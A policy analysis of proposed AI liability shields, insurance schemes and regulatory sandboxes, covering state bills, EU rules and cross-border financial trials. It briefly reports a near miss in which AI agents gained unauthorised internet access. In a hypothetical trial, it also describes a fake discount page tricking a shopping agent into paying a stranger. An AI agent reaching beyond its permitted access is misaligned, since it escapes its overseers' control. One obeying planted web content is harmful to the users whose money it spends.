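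A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI was changing too fast for ordinary agencies to regulate. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, objecting to undefined terms such as "heightened care". The Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed it, arguing that courts could already take good standards into account and that a company shouldn't escape liability because its certifier had set poor ones. The California Senate Judiciary Committee worried that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become one of these certifiers.

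McNerney first agreed to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, unless admissible evidence contradicted this. Later versions of the bill dropped the presumption too. By July 2026, AI safety groups supported the bill and tech trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

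SB 813 became law in September 2026. Under the final text, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The consumer lawyers had said courts already treated audits in much the same way. Audits remain voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the state has until 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers.

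Ohio's House Bill 628 would give companies much more protection by creating a presumption against liability for any AI that a licensed private body has verified (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). The presumption would apply only to the risks that the body had checked, so a certificate for privacy wouldn't help a company against a claim about a biological weapon.

To overcome the presumption, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They would have to prove that the defendant committed one of several listed faults, such as recklessness or hiding a known risk from the verifier, and that this caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list, so if a developer overlooked a dangerous flaw but kept all its promises to the verifier, its victims would probably lose.

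The Ohio bill does give verifiers a reason to be strict, since the attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified caused the type of material harm the verifier was licensed to prevent. The bill was still in committee in May 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives (*House Bill 628*).

Connecticut's legislature passed a more modest scheme that month, a pilot with up to five verifiers. A verified company gets "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, according to Fathom, which promotes such schemes, but it can't use its verification in state enforcement actions, according to the auditing firm BABL AI. Virginia has only ordered a study of verification bodies, under a law its governor signed in April (Fathom, 2026).

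### The Illinois shield for the largest disasters

Unlike the verification bills, Illinois's SB 3444 protected developers only when the harm was enormous. Cutinello describes it as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

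A developer would not have been liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a report on its safety assessments. It could have redacted trade secrets from both documents. No one outside the company would have had to check whether the protocol was adequate.

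A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a US federal agency evaluate its models. The agreement with the agency had to allow for testing, but the models didn't have to pass. A developer could therefore have submitted a dangerous model, released it despite a bad result, and still been protected, although a bad enough result might have helped to prove recklessness.

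The threshold also created a strange incentive. If a model helped someone build a weapon that killed 99 people and caused no other serious injuries, ordinary negligence law would apply. If the weapon killed one more person, the developer could escape liability for all 100 deaths. Liability relief usually protects companies from many small claims, but this bill would have left those in place and removed the most serious claims.

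Two legal scholars who spoke to Fortune were just as critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that fault typically doesn't matter in highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Before disowning the liability protection, OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

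The bill stalled on 22 May, when the state senate sent it back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, Illinois instead enacted the audit bill that both companies had endorsed. It requires large developers to write plans for reducing risk and undergo an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

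### Strict liability and no safe harbours

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, wants developers to face more liability for catastrophes. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make developers strictly liable if they had used more than 10^26 calculations in a training run, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. This liability would start at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model would be exempt from it, though not from existing law.

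The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that frontier AI resembles blasting or storing explosives, where some danger remains however careful the company is. It adds that victims can't prove negligence if the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Under its model bill, a developer could not defend itself by citing a regulator's approval or by arguing that its model had acted autonomously. California already bars the autonomy defence under a law described in EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

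Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but it doesn't give a developer more money to pay them. The institute says no insurer could absorb the harms it has in mind, yet its bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or reserves. The bill does make all the frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly liable, so a victim could claim the whole loss from any of them. That helps if a small developer adapted a rich one's model, but even together, the developers might be unable to pay.

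Strict liability can even give a developer less reason to be careful than negligence law does. Suppose the developer with $50 billion could halve the 1-in-10,000 risk with a precaution costing $4 million a year. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $5 million without the precaution and $6.5 million with it, because it pays for the precaution and still has $2.5 million of expected liability. Under negligence law, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing for the remaining accidents, so its expected cost would be $5 million without the precaution and $4 million with it. The developer would therefore save money by taking the precaution under negligence law, but not under strict liability.

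That result depends on courts being able to tell whether the developer took the precaution, and the institute doubts they can. Sandbox records could help, because they would show what the developer knew and did. Better records weaken the case for strict liability. If the records stay secret or the developer's own staff choose what goes into them, the institute has the better argument.

ARI, which wants government examiners to test frontier models, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that complying with a federal AI law shouldn't create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. ARI's position wouldn't stop a court from treating compliance as evidence of care.

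| Proposal | Who gets protection | From what | In return for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, original version | Anyone sued over a certified model or product | Injury and property claims, unless the misconduct was intentional | Private certification | Abandoned |
| California SB 813, as enacted | Nobody automatically | Nothing; an audit counts as evidence | A voluntary audit | Law since September 2026 |
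| Ohio HB 628 | Defendants sued over verified AI | Claims about the verified risks, including ordinary carelessness | Private verification and continued monitoring | In a House committee in May 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies with verified AI | Nothing outright; verification helps as evidence | Voluntary verification | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Frontier developers | Claims over critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | A published safety protocol and report | Sent back to committee in May 2026 |
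| Future of Life Institute | Companies that only use or build on models | The bill's new strict liability | Independence from the developer | Model bill |
| ARI | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | Policy position |

### Relief from fines and for reported incidents

A regulator could protect a developer from fines while leaving it liable for damages, as Article 57(12) of the EU's AI Act does. This keeps most of the benefit of guidance, and victims lose little, because fines normally go to the state.

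It doesn't remove the fear that a disclosure will help someone sue. A legislature could address that fear more narrowly by barring claimants from using the report itself in court, while letting them prove the same facts from the company's ordinary records. Reporting would then leave neither the developer nor its victims worse off than if the developer had kept quiet.

Relief could also depend on prompt reporting, as it has in US aviation for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, and it doesn't affect lawsuits.

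Relief from fines, without relief from damages, would work well for near misses with AI agents. In May, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised internet access. A promise not to fine the company for it might have encouraged it to alert a regulator. Hardly anyone had suffered a loss at that stage, so relief from damages would have added almost no further incentive.

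Offering developers relief for prompt reporting makes little sense after a catastrophe. The public will learn about mass deaths or a failed power grid even if the developer does not report them, so a legislature would be giving up the victims' claims for information it would soon have anyway. Such relief should therefore exclude incidents that cause serious harm, as it does in aviation.

### Insurance and the nuclear cap

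Compulsory insurance deals with the judgment-proof problem more directly, because it adds money that the developer doesn't have. The developer in the example wouldn't voluntarily insure against the full $1 trillion, because even with no profit for the insurer, the policy would cost $100 million a year and replace an expected loss of only $5 million.

Suppose the law required $50 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $50 billion. Victims of the $1 trillion disaster could then recover $100 billion, and the expected payment would double to $10 million a year. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's security and charge less if the security was good. But 90% of the harm would still be uncompensated, even if insurers were willing to sell such a large policy.

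Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. If the true risk were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the fair premium would be 100 times as high. For smaller disasters, insurers would have more evidence for estimating the risk and could cover the whole loss. But a company with full immunity would have no reason to buy this insurance, since it couldn't owe damages.

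The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act caps the industry's liability for a radiation accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Reactor operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, they all contribute to a second layer of compensation. For damage above the cap, victims would depend on Congress.

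Kierans and colleagues see the cap as a possible model for AI, because developers might adopt stricter safety standards in return for one. They also acknowledge its main weakness, that limiting liability doesn't limit the harm. Whether a cap helps victims depends on how much money the scheme guarantees. If the law only capped the developer's liability at $20 billion, victims of the $1 trillion disaster would get $20 billion instead of $50 billion. If five developers each had to contribute $20 billion after a disaster, victims would get $100 billion.

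A shared fund would also give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear industry can spread the cost over dozens of reactors, while there are only a few frontier developers, and a disaster that turned the public against AI might leave all of them short of money at once. The nuclear cap also comes with much stricter regulation. Nobody can run a reactor without a federal licence and regular inspections, whereas frontier developers in the United States need no such licence. Giving them the cap without the licensing would benefit the industry without much of what protects the public.

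### A small trial of a very capable model

A small trial makes ordinary losses easier to pay for. If the mortgage assistant could cost each of 500 borrowers at most £20,000, the bank's worst case would be £10 million. The bank could set that amount aside in advance, so it wouldn't need liability relief.

Having fewer users doesn't weaken the model's most dangerous abilities. Even so, suppose that restricting access reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The expected harm would fall from $100 million to $1 million, and the developer's expected liability from $5 million to $50,000. If the disaster happened, the developer could still pay only 5% of the cost.

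The argument that fear of liability keeps developers out is much weaker here. A developer that believed its trial was this safe would be asking for protection from an expected cost of $50,000 a year. If it refused to take part without that protection, the regulator would have good reason to ask whether it believed its own risk estimate.

The arguments about disclosure and guidance still hold when the possible harm is catastrophic, because a regulator can learn a lot from a small trial of a powerful model. But relief from fines and some protection for incident reports would provide most of the relief these arguments justify. The objection about consent also holds in full, because the 500 borrowers can agree to the trial, but most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt are not among them.

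Liability relief would also be hard to confine to the trial. Suppose the developer sells the same model to the public, and an attacker uses it to help shut down a power grid. The developer would have a reason to claim that the attacker used the trial version, and the victims might have no way to check. Any law granting such relief would have to make the developer prove from its logs that the harm came from the trial.

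## Why startups enter sandboxes and frontier developers rarely do

A sandbox can give a startup a licence, free advice and a better chance of raising money. A frontier developer needs none of these, and a trial could delay a product it can already sell. Participant lists mostly fit this explanation, although they include more large companies than the reputation of sandboxes suggests.

### Who has taken part

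In 2025, 87% of the firms that applied to the FCA's sandbox or its advice service, Innovation Pathways, were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. About 31% of the applications involved AI, usually in a narrow product. Bourn AI, for example, used generative AI and other methods to assess small businesses for loans against unpaid invoices.

The FCA's sandbox has become harder to get into. *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) records that the FCA accepted 168 of 578 applications (29%) up to the end of 2022. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142 (10%), though some of the others may still have been waiting for a decision.

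Spain's pilot is a better test of whether model developers want to take part, because it was open to them. While the AI Act was still a draft, the news site Sifted reported that the pilot was aimed at companies working on foundation (general-purpose) models as well as high-risk systems. But all 12 projects chosen from 44 applications were high-risk systems with a defined use, according to *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. The announcement names only the successful applicants, so a model developer may have applied and been rejected.

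| Scheme | Participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox and Innovation Pathways (2025 applicants) | Mostly start-ups with fewer than ten staff | Mostly payments, digital assets, investments and wholesale markets |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Large firms such as Barclays, NatWest, Santander and UBS, with some smaller ones | Uses such as investment support, payments by agents and money-laundering checks |
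| Spain's AI Act pilot | Airbus, the owner of the job site InfoJobs, and firms such as Shakers and Tucuvi | Uses such as ranking job applicants, credit scoring, facial recognition and phone calls to patients |
| Norway's data protection sandbox | Small firms such as Finterai and Mobai, and the university NTNU | Uses such as detecting money laundering, facial recognition and office work with Copilot |
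| Hong Kong's first generative AI round | Ten banks and four technology companies | Banking tasks |
| Singapore's privacy technology sandbox | Companies including Meta, Mastercard and TikTok | Ways to use data while protecting privacy |

None of the participants named here is known to have entered its own frontier model as the product being tested. Two cases come close. The model developers Alibaba Cloud and Baidu joined Hong Kong's sandbox, but for banking tasks. The Datasphere Initiative reports that Meta, another model developer, asked Singapore's regulator how privacy law applied to a new method of measuring online advertising. There may be clearer exceptions among the world's 90 AI sandboxes.

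### What a startup gains

Finterai wanted several banks to train a shared model to detect money laundering, but privacy rules prevented them from sharing their customers' transactions. It used the Norwegian sandbox to explore federated learning, in which each bank trains the model on its own data and shares only what the model has learned. According to the Datasphere Initiative, the project helped clarify who was responsible for the data and how much of it the banks could use. Finterai could have asked a lawyer for an opinion on those points, but the sandbox let it hear from the authority that enforces the rules.

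Investors also notice sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative cites an FCA finding that at least 40% of firms that completed tests in the first round received investment during or soon after the trial. That figure means little by itself, because many of them would have raised money anyway.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examines how much difference the FCA's sandbox made to firms' fundraising. It covers firms from the first five rounds, which began between November 2016 and April 2019. The sample contains 56 firms and excludes large companies, such as Lloyds and HSBC, and firms with incomplete records.

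The FCA had admitted these firms in batches, so the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. Because both groups were eventually admitted, the comparison removes much of the difference between firms the FCA accepts and firms it doesn't. The researchers also matched 54 of the firms with 158 firms outside the sandbox that were similar in age, location, industry and business stage and had chief executives of the same gender.

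Both comparisons gave almost the same result. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, which the researchers valued at $700,000 for an average deal. The chance that a firm would raise any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points from an average of around 6%, an increase of about half.

The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. If a firm raised money 50% more often and the sums stayed the same, it would raise 50% more in total, not 15%. The 15% comes from analysing the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, a common way to include quarters when a firm raised nothing. Because the data contain so many zeros, the result depends partly on the unit of money used. The researchers also tried methods that handle zeros differently, and still found that entry helped.

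The increase was larger for small and young firms, and smaller where the chief executive had a background in law. More first-time investors and more foreign investors also put money in. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox reassured investors who knew little about a firm and made regulation easier for firms to handle. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that participants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

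### Did the sandbox help firms or pick strong ones?

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about the same British scheme. It compared each participant with one outsider founded in the same industry and year. Participants did better than the outsiders, but there was no evidence that participants did better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the FCA had picked firms that were already stronger.

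The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues had fundraising data on only 38 participants, so they could easily have missed a 15% increase. The effect in the other study faded after about two years, and such a brief boost would be hard to see in Hellmann and colleagues' averages, which covered up to three years on either side of entry.

But the design used by Cornelli and colleagues has a weakness that their checks don't fully remove. The FCA admits only firms that are ready to test, and such firms are also likely to be looking for money to launch their products. Fundraising might therefore rise around the time of entry even if the sandbox had no effect. The researchers found no unusual rise in funding before entry. This rules out a gradual build-up, but firms may still have applied just as they were about to seek investors.

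A better comparison would be with applicants that the FCA narrowly rejected, because they also thought they were ready. There are now many more of these applicants than in the first rounds. Until someone makes that comparison, it's reasonable to believe that the sandbox helps some young firms raise money, but not to rely on the 15% figure.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that after one startup entered the sandbox, more startups appeared in the same industry and raised more money. One possible reason is that competitors can copy an approach once they know the regulator accepts it. If so, a company can learn from a sandbox without joining it, and large companies with good lawyers are well placed to do that.

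### Free places for small firms and fees for large ones

EU law lets SMEs, including start-ups, join national AI sandboxes for free unless their project causes exceptional costs, which the authority must warn them about in advance. Under the final rules in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487 av 10. november 2026* (2026), authorities can charge other companies the actual cost of their participation but must tell them the fee before they start.

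Fees at that level would hardly matter to a frontier developer. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, three evaluators working on a trial for six months would cost $525,000, about as much as the developer with a turnover of €20 billion would take in over 15 minutes.

Priority matters more, because places are scarce. An SME that meets the criteria and has a registered office or branch in the EU goes ahead of larger companies. If an authority has the staff for five projects and eight suitable SMEs apply, a large company may not get in even if it offers to pay. The chance for regulators to learn from a frontier developer would count in its favour only if places remained after the SMEs were admitted.

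### Small firms and the cost of taking part

A sandbox place takes up employees' time even when it is free. Nico de Luis, the chief executive of Shakers, a Madrid recruitment startup that later won a place in Spain's pilot, told Sifted that financial support would let the company hire another person to handle the paperwork and deal with the government. Assigning one employee to a trial would take up 11% of the workforce at a startup with nine employees, but 0.02% at a developer with 5,000.

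The Regulatory Review reports that some critics expect sandboxes to favour large companies, because they doubt that small firms have the legal and compliance staff to handle the application and the supervision that follows. Research on the FCA's sandbox, described by FF News, found that many firms struggled to find willing customers and to run a test alongside their normal business. The research suggested that start-ups invest in legal and compliance skills.

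The FCA's figures show that tiny firms apply in large numbers, so the burden doesn't deter all of them. But the FCA often rejects some types of proposal, such as those for tokenised assets, because they lack a suitable testing plan, and these firms are short of the skills needed to write one. The AI Act requires simple procedures for this reason. A grant for staff time would probably help a nine-person company more than a waived fee.

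### A frontier developer's choice

Suppose a frontier developer has built an agent that shops for its users, and is deciding whether to put it through an EU sandbox before release. The developer expects sales of €400 million a year. The process would take nine months, three for a decision and six for the trial. If the developer waited that long to release the agent anywhere, it would lose €300 million in sales.

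In return, the developer might get protection from fines. Suppose it would otherwise face a 1-in-20 chance of the maximum fine, which would be €600 million for this company, and the sandbox removed that risk completely. The protection would be worth €30 million, a tenth of the lost sales. Even that estimate is generous, since it's unclear whether the protection covers the rules on models at all.

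The delay would cost less if the trial overlapped with development, or if the developer held the agent back in only one market. If the EU accounted for a quarter of sales, for example, a delay there would cost €75 million. Even then, the protection wouldn't be worth the delay. A startup that has no sales yet, or can't legally sell without a licence, loses much less by waiting.

Most of the other benefits are also worth less to a frontier developer:

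- It needs no licence to release a general-purpose model.
- Its main products are already on the market, where it can study millions of users without a sandbox, and the EU's sandboxes are for systems that haven't been released.
- It has its own lawyers and can take questions directly to the AI Office. Voluntary government testing also gives it some of the expert scrutiny that a sandbox might provide.
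- Investors already know who it is, so a regulator's acceptance would tell them little.

Its lawyers could even keep it out of the FCA's sandbox, which is for firms that need the help.

The risk of leaking secrets is another reason to stay away. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, lists confidentiality among the concerns that may make sandboxes unattractive, along with the lack of any relaxation of the rules during a trial. EU authorities have to protect confidential information, but they are also supposed to share what they learn. A Spanish bill would require the authorities for every sector a sandbox covers to take part, along with those for the fundamental rights involved, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). That might mean two or three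 bodies for a ranking tool but a dozen for a model that people use in medicine, banking and schools, and each additional body would be another place from which details of the model could leak.

A frontier developer still has one good reason to join a sandbox, which is to influence rules and standards. Spain's ministry said in 2025 that the guides from its pilot would help influence European rules and standards, so companies in the pilot had a chance to shape how others will have to comply. The Datasphere Initiative likewise thinks large companies care less about clarifying one country's rules than about shaping standards and earning trust. But a frontier developer has other ways to influence standards, and it can read the published guides without taking part.

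### Large companies in sandboxes

Sandboxes serve large companies as well as SMEs. The FCA (2026) chose Barclays, Experian, UBS and part of Lloyds for the second group in AI Live Testing, which began testing in April. These companies have plenty of lawyers, but they still benefit from finding out early what their regulator would object to, because it can penalise them for a bad product. The FCA wants more established firms to use its services, particularly in wholesale markets and general insurance.

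Whether a company enters a sandbox seems to depend more on whether it works under a regulator's rules than on its size. A bank with 80,000 employees and a startup with eight can both be unsure whether an AI tool is giving regulated advice. A frontier developer would have the same problem if it sold the tool itself, but not when it sells only the model.

Large technology companies also take part as suppliers. The chip maker Nvidia provides computing power and software for the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, where firms develop AI applications before they try them in the market. The FCA accepted 17% of the 132 applications to the scheme in 2025. Startups can use equipment they might not be able to afford, and Nvidia gets possible customers who have learned to build on its products. The Datasphere Initiative warns that test environments run by technology companies can steer users towards one company's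 tools. The same could happen in a public sandbox that relies on one supplier.

Frontier developers can benefit in a similar way when someone else tests a product built on their model. Airbus entered Spain's pilot with an assistant that uses Google's Gemini to answer operators' questions about standard work instructions. NHS England used Anthropic's Claude in its trial of a tool that summarises hospital notes. The developer may sell more of its model if such a trial goes well, but the company or hospital that entered the product has to explain any failure.

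This arrangement suits the developer better than entering its own model. Airbus and NHS England do the paperwork, and the developer doesn't have to delay a release or open its research to a regulator. The regulator gets a useful trial of one product but has little leverage over the company that could fix the model. A sandbox could require the developer's cooperation for entry, but that would mostly affect startups, which can't make a much larger supplier cooperate.

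### Admission as an official endorsement

The funding research gives some support to the critics in The Regulatory Review who say that the FCA's sandbox made firms look legitimate. Cornelli and colleagues found the strongest effect on fundraising in the first two quarters after entry, when most firms would still have been running a six-month test or have only just finished one. If the sandbox caused the increase in fundraising, investors were responding mainly to firms' admission, because few test results were available yet.

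Admission to the FCA's sandbox is useful information for an investor, because the FCA is selective and the firms it chose did better than similar outsiders in the study by Hellmann and colleagues. But admission doesn't show that a firm's product is safe to use. A customer who sees that a regulator accepted an automated adviser may assume that someone has checked the advice, when the purpose of the trial is to find out whether the advice is good.

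Governments send mixed signals about what finishing a sandbox means. Finishing an EU sandbox doesn't count as approval, but Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reports that a secretary of state presented diplomas for the 11 systems that had finished Spain's pilot at its closing event in June 2026. Specialists can also overstate what participation means. The Datasphere Initiative wrote in 2026 that it "may create a formal presumption of regulatory compliance", which the final EU rules rule out.

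Reputation is also the benefit a frontier developer might want most. It doesn't need a regulator's name to attract investors, but it might like to tell worried politicians and customers that its model had been through an official sandbox. A regulator would find this claim hard to correct if the trial had covered only a shopping agent and nobody had tested the model's knowledge of weapons. A frontier developer that exaggerated its sandbox experience could mislead most of the public, compared with a few thousand people for a small startup.

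The sandbox plan could prevent some of this by forbidding the company to advertise its participation, or by requiring every mention to state which product and which risks the trial covered. The regulator could also publish a list of what it didn't test. Another argument for these conditions is that they would make the sandbox less attractive to a developer mainly interested in publicity.

### What would change the developer's choice

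Requiring government approval before the release of a frontier model would most change developers' choice about whether to enter a sandbox. Like a financial startup in 2015, a developer would then be unable to sell its product until the government agreed. Suppose approval took nine months, but a sandbox let the developer serve 10,000 customers after three. The trial would then allow some sales six months early, instead of delaying them, and produce evidence for the full application.

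The EU could make a smaller change by opening its sandboxes to models and to products already on sale, and by stating that the protection from fines covers the rules on models. The shopping agent's developer could then release it during the trial and lose no sales, so protection worth €30 million would easily justify a fee of €500,000. The developer would still have to decide whether the protection was worth showing its research to the authority. The public would benefit less, because the trial would no longer limit how many people used the agent while the regulator studied it.

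The EU could also give everyone who finishes a sandbox a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities would assume the product met the law unless someone showed otherwise. Companies with high-risk systems can already get this presumption by following official European technical standards, and Ahern thinks sandboxes may be less attractive without it. Offering it would bring in more companies, perhaps including frontier developers. But it would turn the unofficial endorsement that critics complain about into a legal one, and few authorities have the evaluators to justify that for a frontier model.

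## Trials in one country of models used worldwide

Even if a frontier developer entered a sandbox, the regulator could relax only its own rules and supervise only what happens in its own territory. But developers often release a model in many countries on the same day, and if they publish the weights, nobody can take the copies back. Regulators have had little success running trials across borders, though government evaluators have had more success testing models together.

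### One release in three places

Suppose a frontier developer tests its shopping agent on 500 British customers in the FCA's sandbox, with a British bank handling the payments. The FCA promises not to take action over how the agent asks customers to approve a purchase. During the six-month trial, the agent buys the wrong item twice in every thousand purchases. The developer also finds that a fake discount page can make the agent pay a stranger. The developer fixes this flaw and releases the agent in Britain, France and Arizona on the same day.

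The trial resolves many regulatory questions in Britain, because the FCA has watched the agent make payments and told the developer how the rules apply. But the FCA's promise covered only the test and bound only the FCA, so the data protection authority could still object to how the agent stores customers' shopping histories.

The promise has no effect in France, because the FCA can't relax French or EU law. The AI Office would probably supervise the agent under the AI Act, since the developer also made the model. The Act requires authorities to take exit reports from EU sandboxes positively into account, but it has no such rule for British trials. The FCA also has the company write the final report, so French officials would be reading the developer's own account.

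Arizona has had its own financial sandbox since 2018, but it covers only customers who live in the state, so the developer would have to apply again. A federal sandbox might not help either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced one in December 2018 and said its relief would also protect companies from state enforcement. Attorneys general from 22 states replied that the bureau had no power to promise that (Hilary Allen, *Sandbox Boundaries*, 2019).

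The evidence from the trial is more useful abroad than the regulatory relief. A fake discount page that fooled the agent in Britain would probably have fooled it in France and Arizona too. The rate of wrong purchases is a weaker guide to how the agent would perform in other countries, because the developer measured it in English and in British shops.

An order to stop can also have more effect abroad than permission does. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic could do this because the model ran on servers the company controlled. If the shopping agent's developer had published its model's weights, a French company could have built its own agent without any of the British trial's limits, and an FCA order wouldn't have shut that agent down.

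### Four ways to work across borders

Authorities can cooperate in several ways to avoid repeating the whole process in each country, though few AI sandboxes so far cover more than one country.

| Method | What the authorities do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sandbox | Run one trial together | A common law, or relief from each authority |
| Recognition | Accept the exit report of the authority that ran the trial | Trust in that authority's standards |
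| Parallel trials | Run separate trials on one shared plan | A product that meets every authority's entry criteria |
| Shared test methods | Run the same tests and draw their own conclusions | Agreement on tasks, settings and scoring |

### Joint sandboxes and recognition in the EU

The EU is the easiest place to try the first two methods, because the AI Act applies in every member state. Article 57(2) lets countries set up a sandbox together. A joint sandbox would suit small states that can't hire enough specialists on their own, but in June 2025 Ahern found no sign that any country was pursuing one.

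Article 58 calls for common principles so that taking part in a sandbox is "mutually and uniformly recognised" and has the same legal effects throughout the EU. If the Lyon startup took its ranking tool to the Spanish sandbox and the Spanish authority approved the startup's check for bias, that approval should count as much in France as a French one would. It would count only under the AI Act, however, because Spanish officials can't relax French employment law.

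Recognition also gives companies more reason to look for a lenient authority, because a favourable exit report from one country would help them in 26 others. Ahern calls this sandbox arbitrage and points to data protection, where national authorities have applied the same EU law differently.

Luxembourg's plans show how such differences could arise with AI. Ahern cites a statement that its sandbox would give participants "an assurance of compliance", although the Act doesn't let a sandbox certify anything. A startup might well prefer this assurance to an exit report alone, and its customers might mistake it for an approval.

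Ahern accepts that competition between regulators can be healthy, and expects companies to prefer a sandbox with a single point of contact to one where they must consult many regulators. The Lyon startup might have a good reason to choose Spain, such as Spanish officials having already supervised a similar tool. The danger is that an authority might attract companies by asking fewer questions.

Some scholars would have preferred central enforcement of the Act. Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board, where every member state has a representative, to coordinate the national sandboxes, but doesn't argue for a central one, which might have been hard to run. The two bodies would issue common rules and help national authorities learn from one another. Ahern also suggests sharing exit reports on a central EU platform, so that French officials, for example, could see how Spanish officials had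 judged a similar tool.

This is a sensible compromise, but two authorities could still apply the same rule to the same bias check and disagree about whether it was good enough. Arbitrage is still mostly a predicted problem, though, because companies have had few national sandboxes to choose from.

The dispute matters less for frontier developers than for companies like the Lyon startup. The AI Office supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own model, and it may open its own sandbox, so frontier developers have little opportunity to choose a more lenient national authority.

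### The Global Financial Innovation Network's trials

The best evidence on parallel trials comes from finance. In 2018 the FCA consulted on a "global sandbox" where companies could test a product in several countries. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of financial regulators, took up the idea and has reported on two rounds.

| | Pilot (2019) | First full round (2020–21) |
|---|---|---|
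| Participating regulators | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms chosen to develop a test plan | 8 | 9 |
| Firms that reached live testing | 0 | 2 |

Two of 82 applications led to a live test. GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) explains what went wrong in the pilot. The regulators had assumed that everyone knew what cross-border testing meant. Some firms wanted to test a product in several markets, but others only wanted an introduction to a foreign regulator. Firms also had to apply to each regulator separately, and some filed as many as 14 applications.

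The regulators spent about six months on test plans with the eight chosen firms, but none produced a plan that satisfied every country. Some products weren't ready. Several firms couldn't find partners abroad. This was a particular problem for suppliers of compliance software, which needed a regulated financial company to work with. Very few large or international firms applied, and GFIN thought this might be because the one-month application window was too short or the benefits were unclear.

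For the next round, the regulators introduced a single application form and a guide to what each of them offered. They also gave each firm a lead regulator as its main contact and designed a joint testing plan. These changes simplified the process for firms but did not make the regulators' requirements more alike. According to GFIN (2022), the regulators had made clear that they would not harmonise their rules.

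A firm still had to meet the criteria of each regulator it applied to. Some regulators accepted firms without a licence, while others required a licence or a licensed partner. Some firms applied to more than a dozen regulators without preparing for each one's criteria, and some wrongly expected the regulators to find partners for them.

Most of the nine firms that got past this stage then withdrew or couldn't get the regulators to agree to their plans. The lead regulators had to coordinate firms and officials across many time zones during a pandemic that ruled out meeting in person. GFIN concluded that the regulators could have prevented delays by agreeing on staffing and confidentiality beforehand.

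Bedrock AI, one of the two firms that reached live testing, worked with four regulators, all from Canadian provinces. Its tool searches companies' public filings for signs of trouble. The other firm, a Polish company called BR-AG, tested a template for sustainability reporting with authorities in Lithuania, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Bermuda. Only one of the 82 applications therefore led to a live test with regulators from more than one country.

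Both products were tools for reporting or supervision. GFIN notes that many countries don't require a licence for such tools, which makes them easier to test across borders. The two successful tests probably needed little relief from existing rules, so they are better evidence that regulators can study a product together than that they can relax their rules together.

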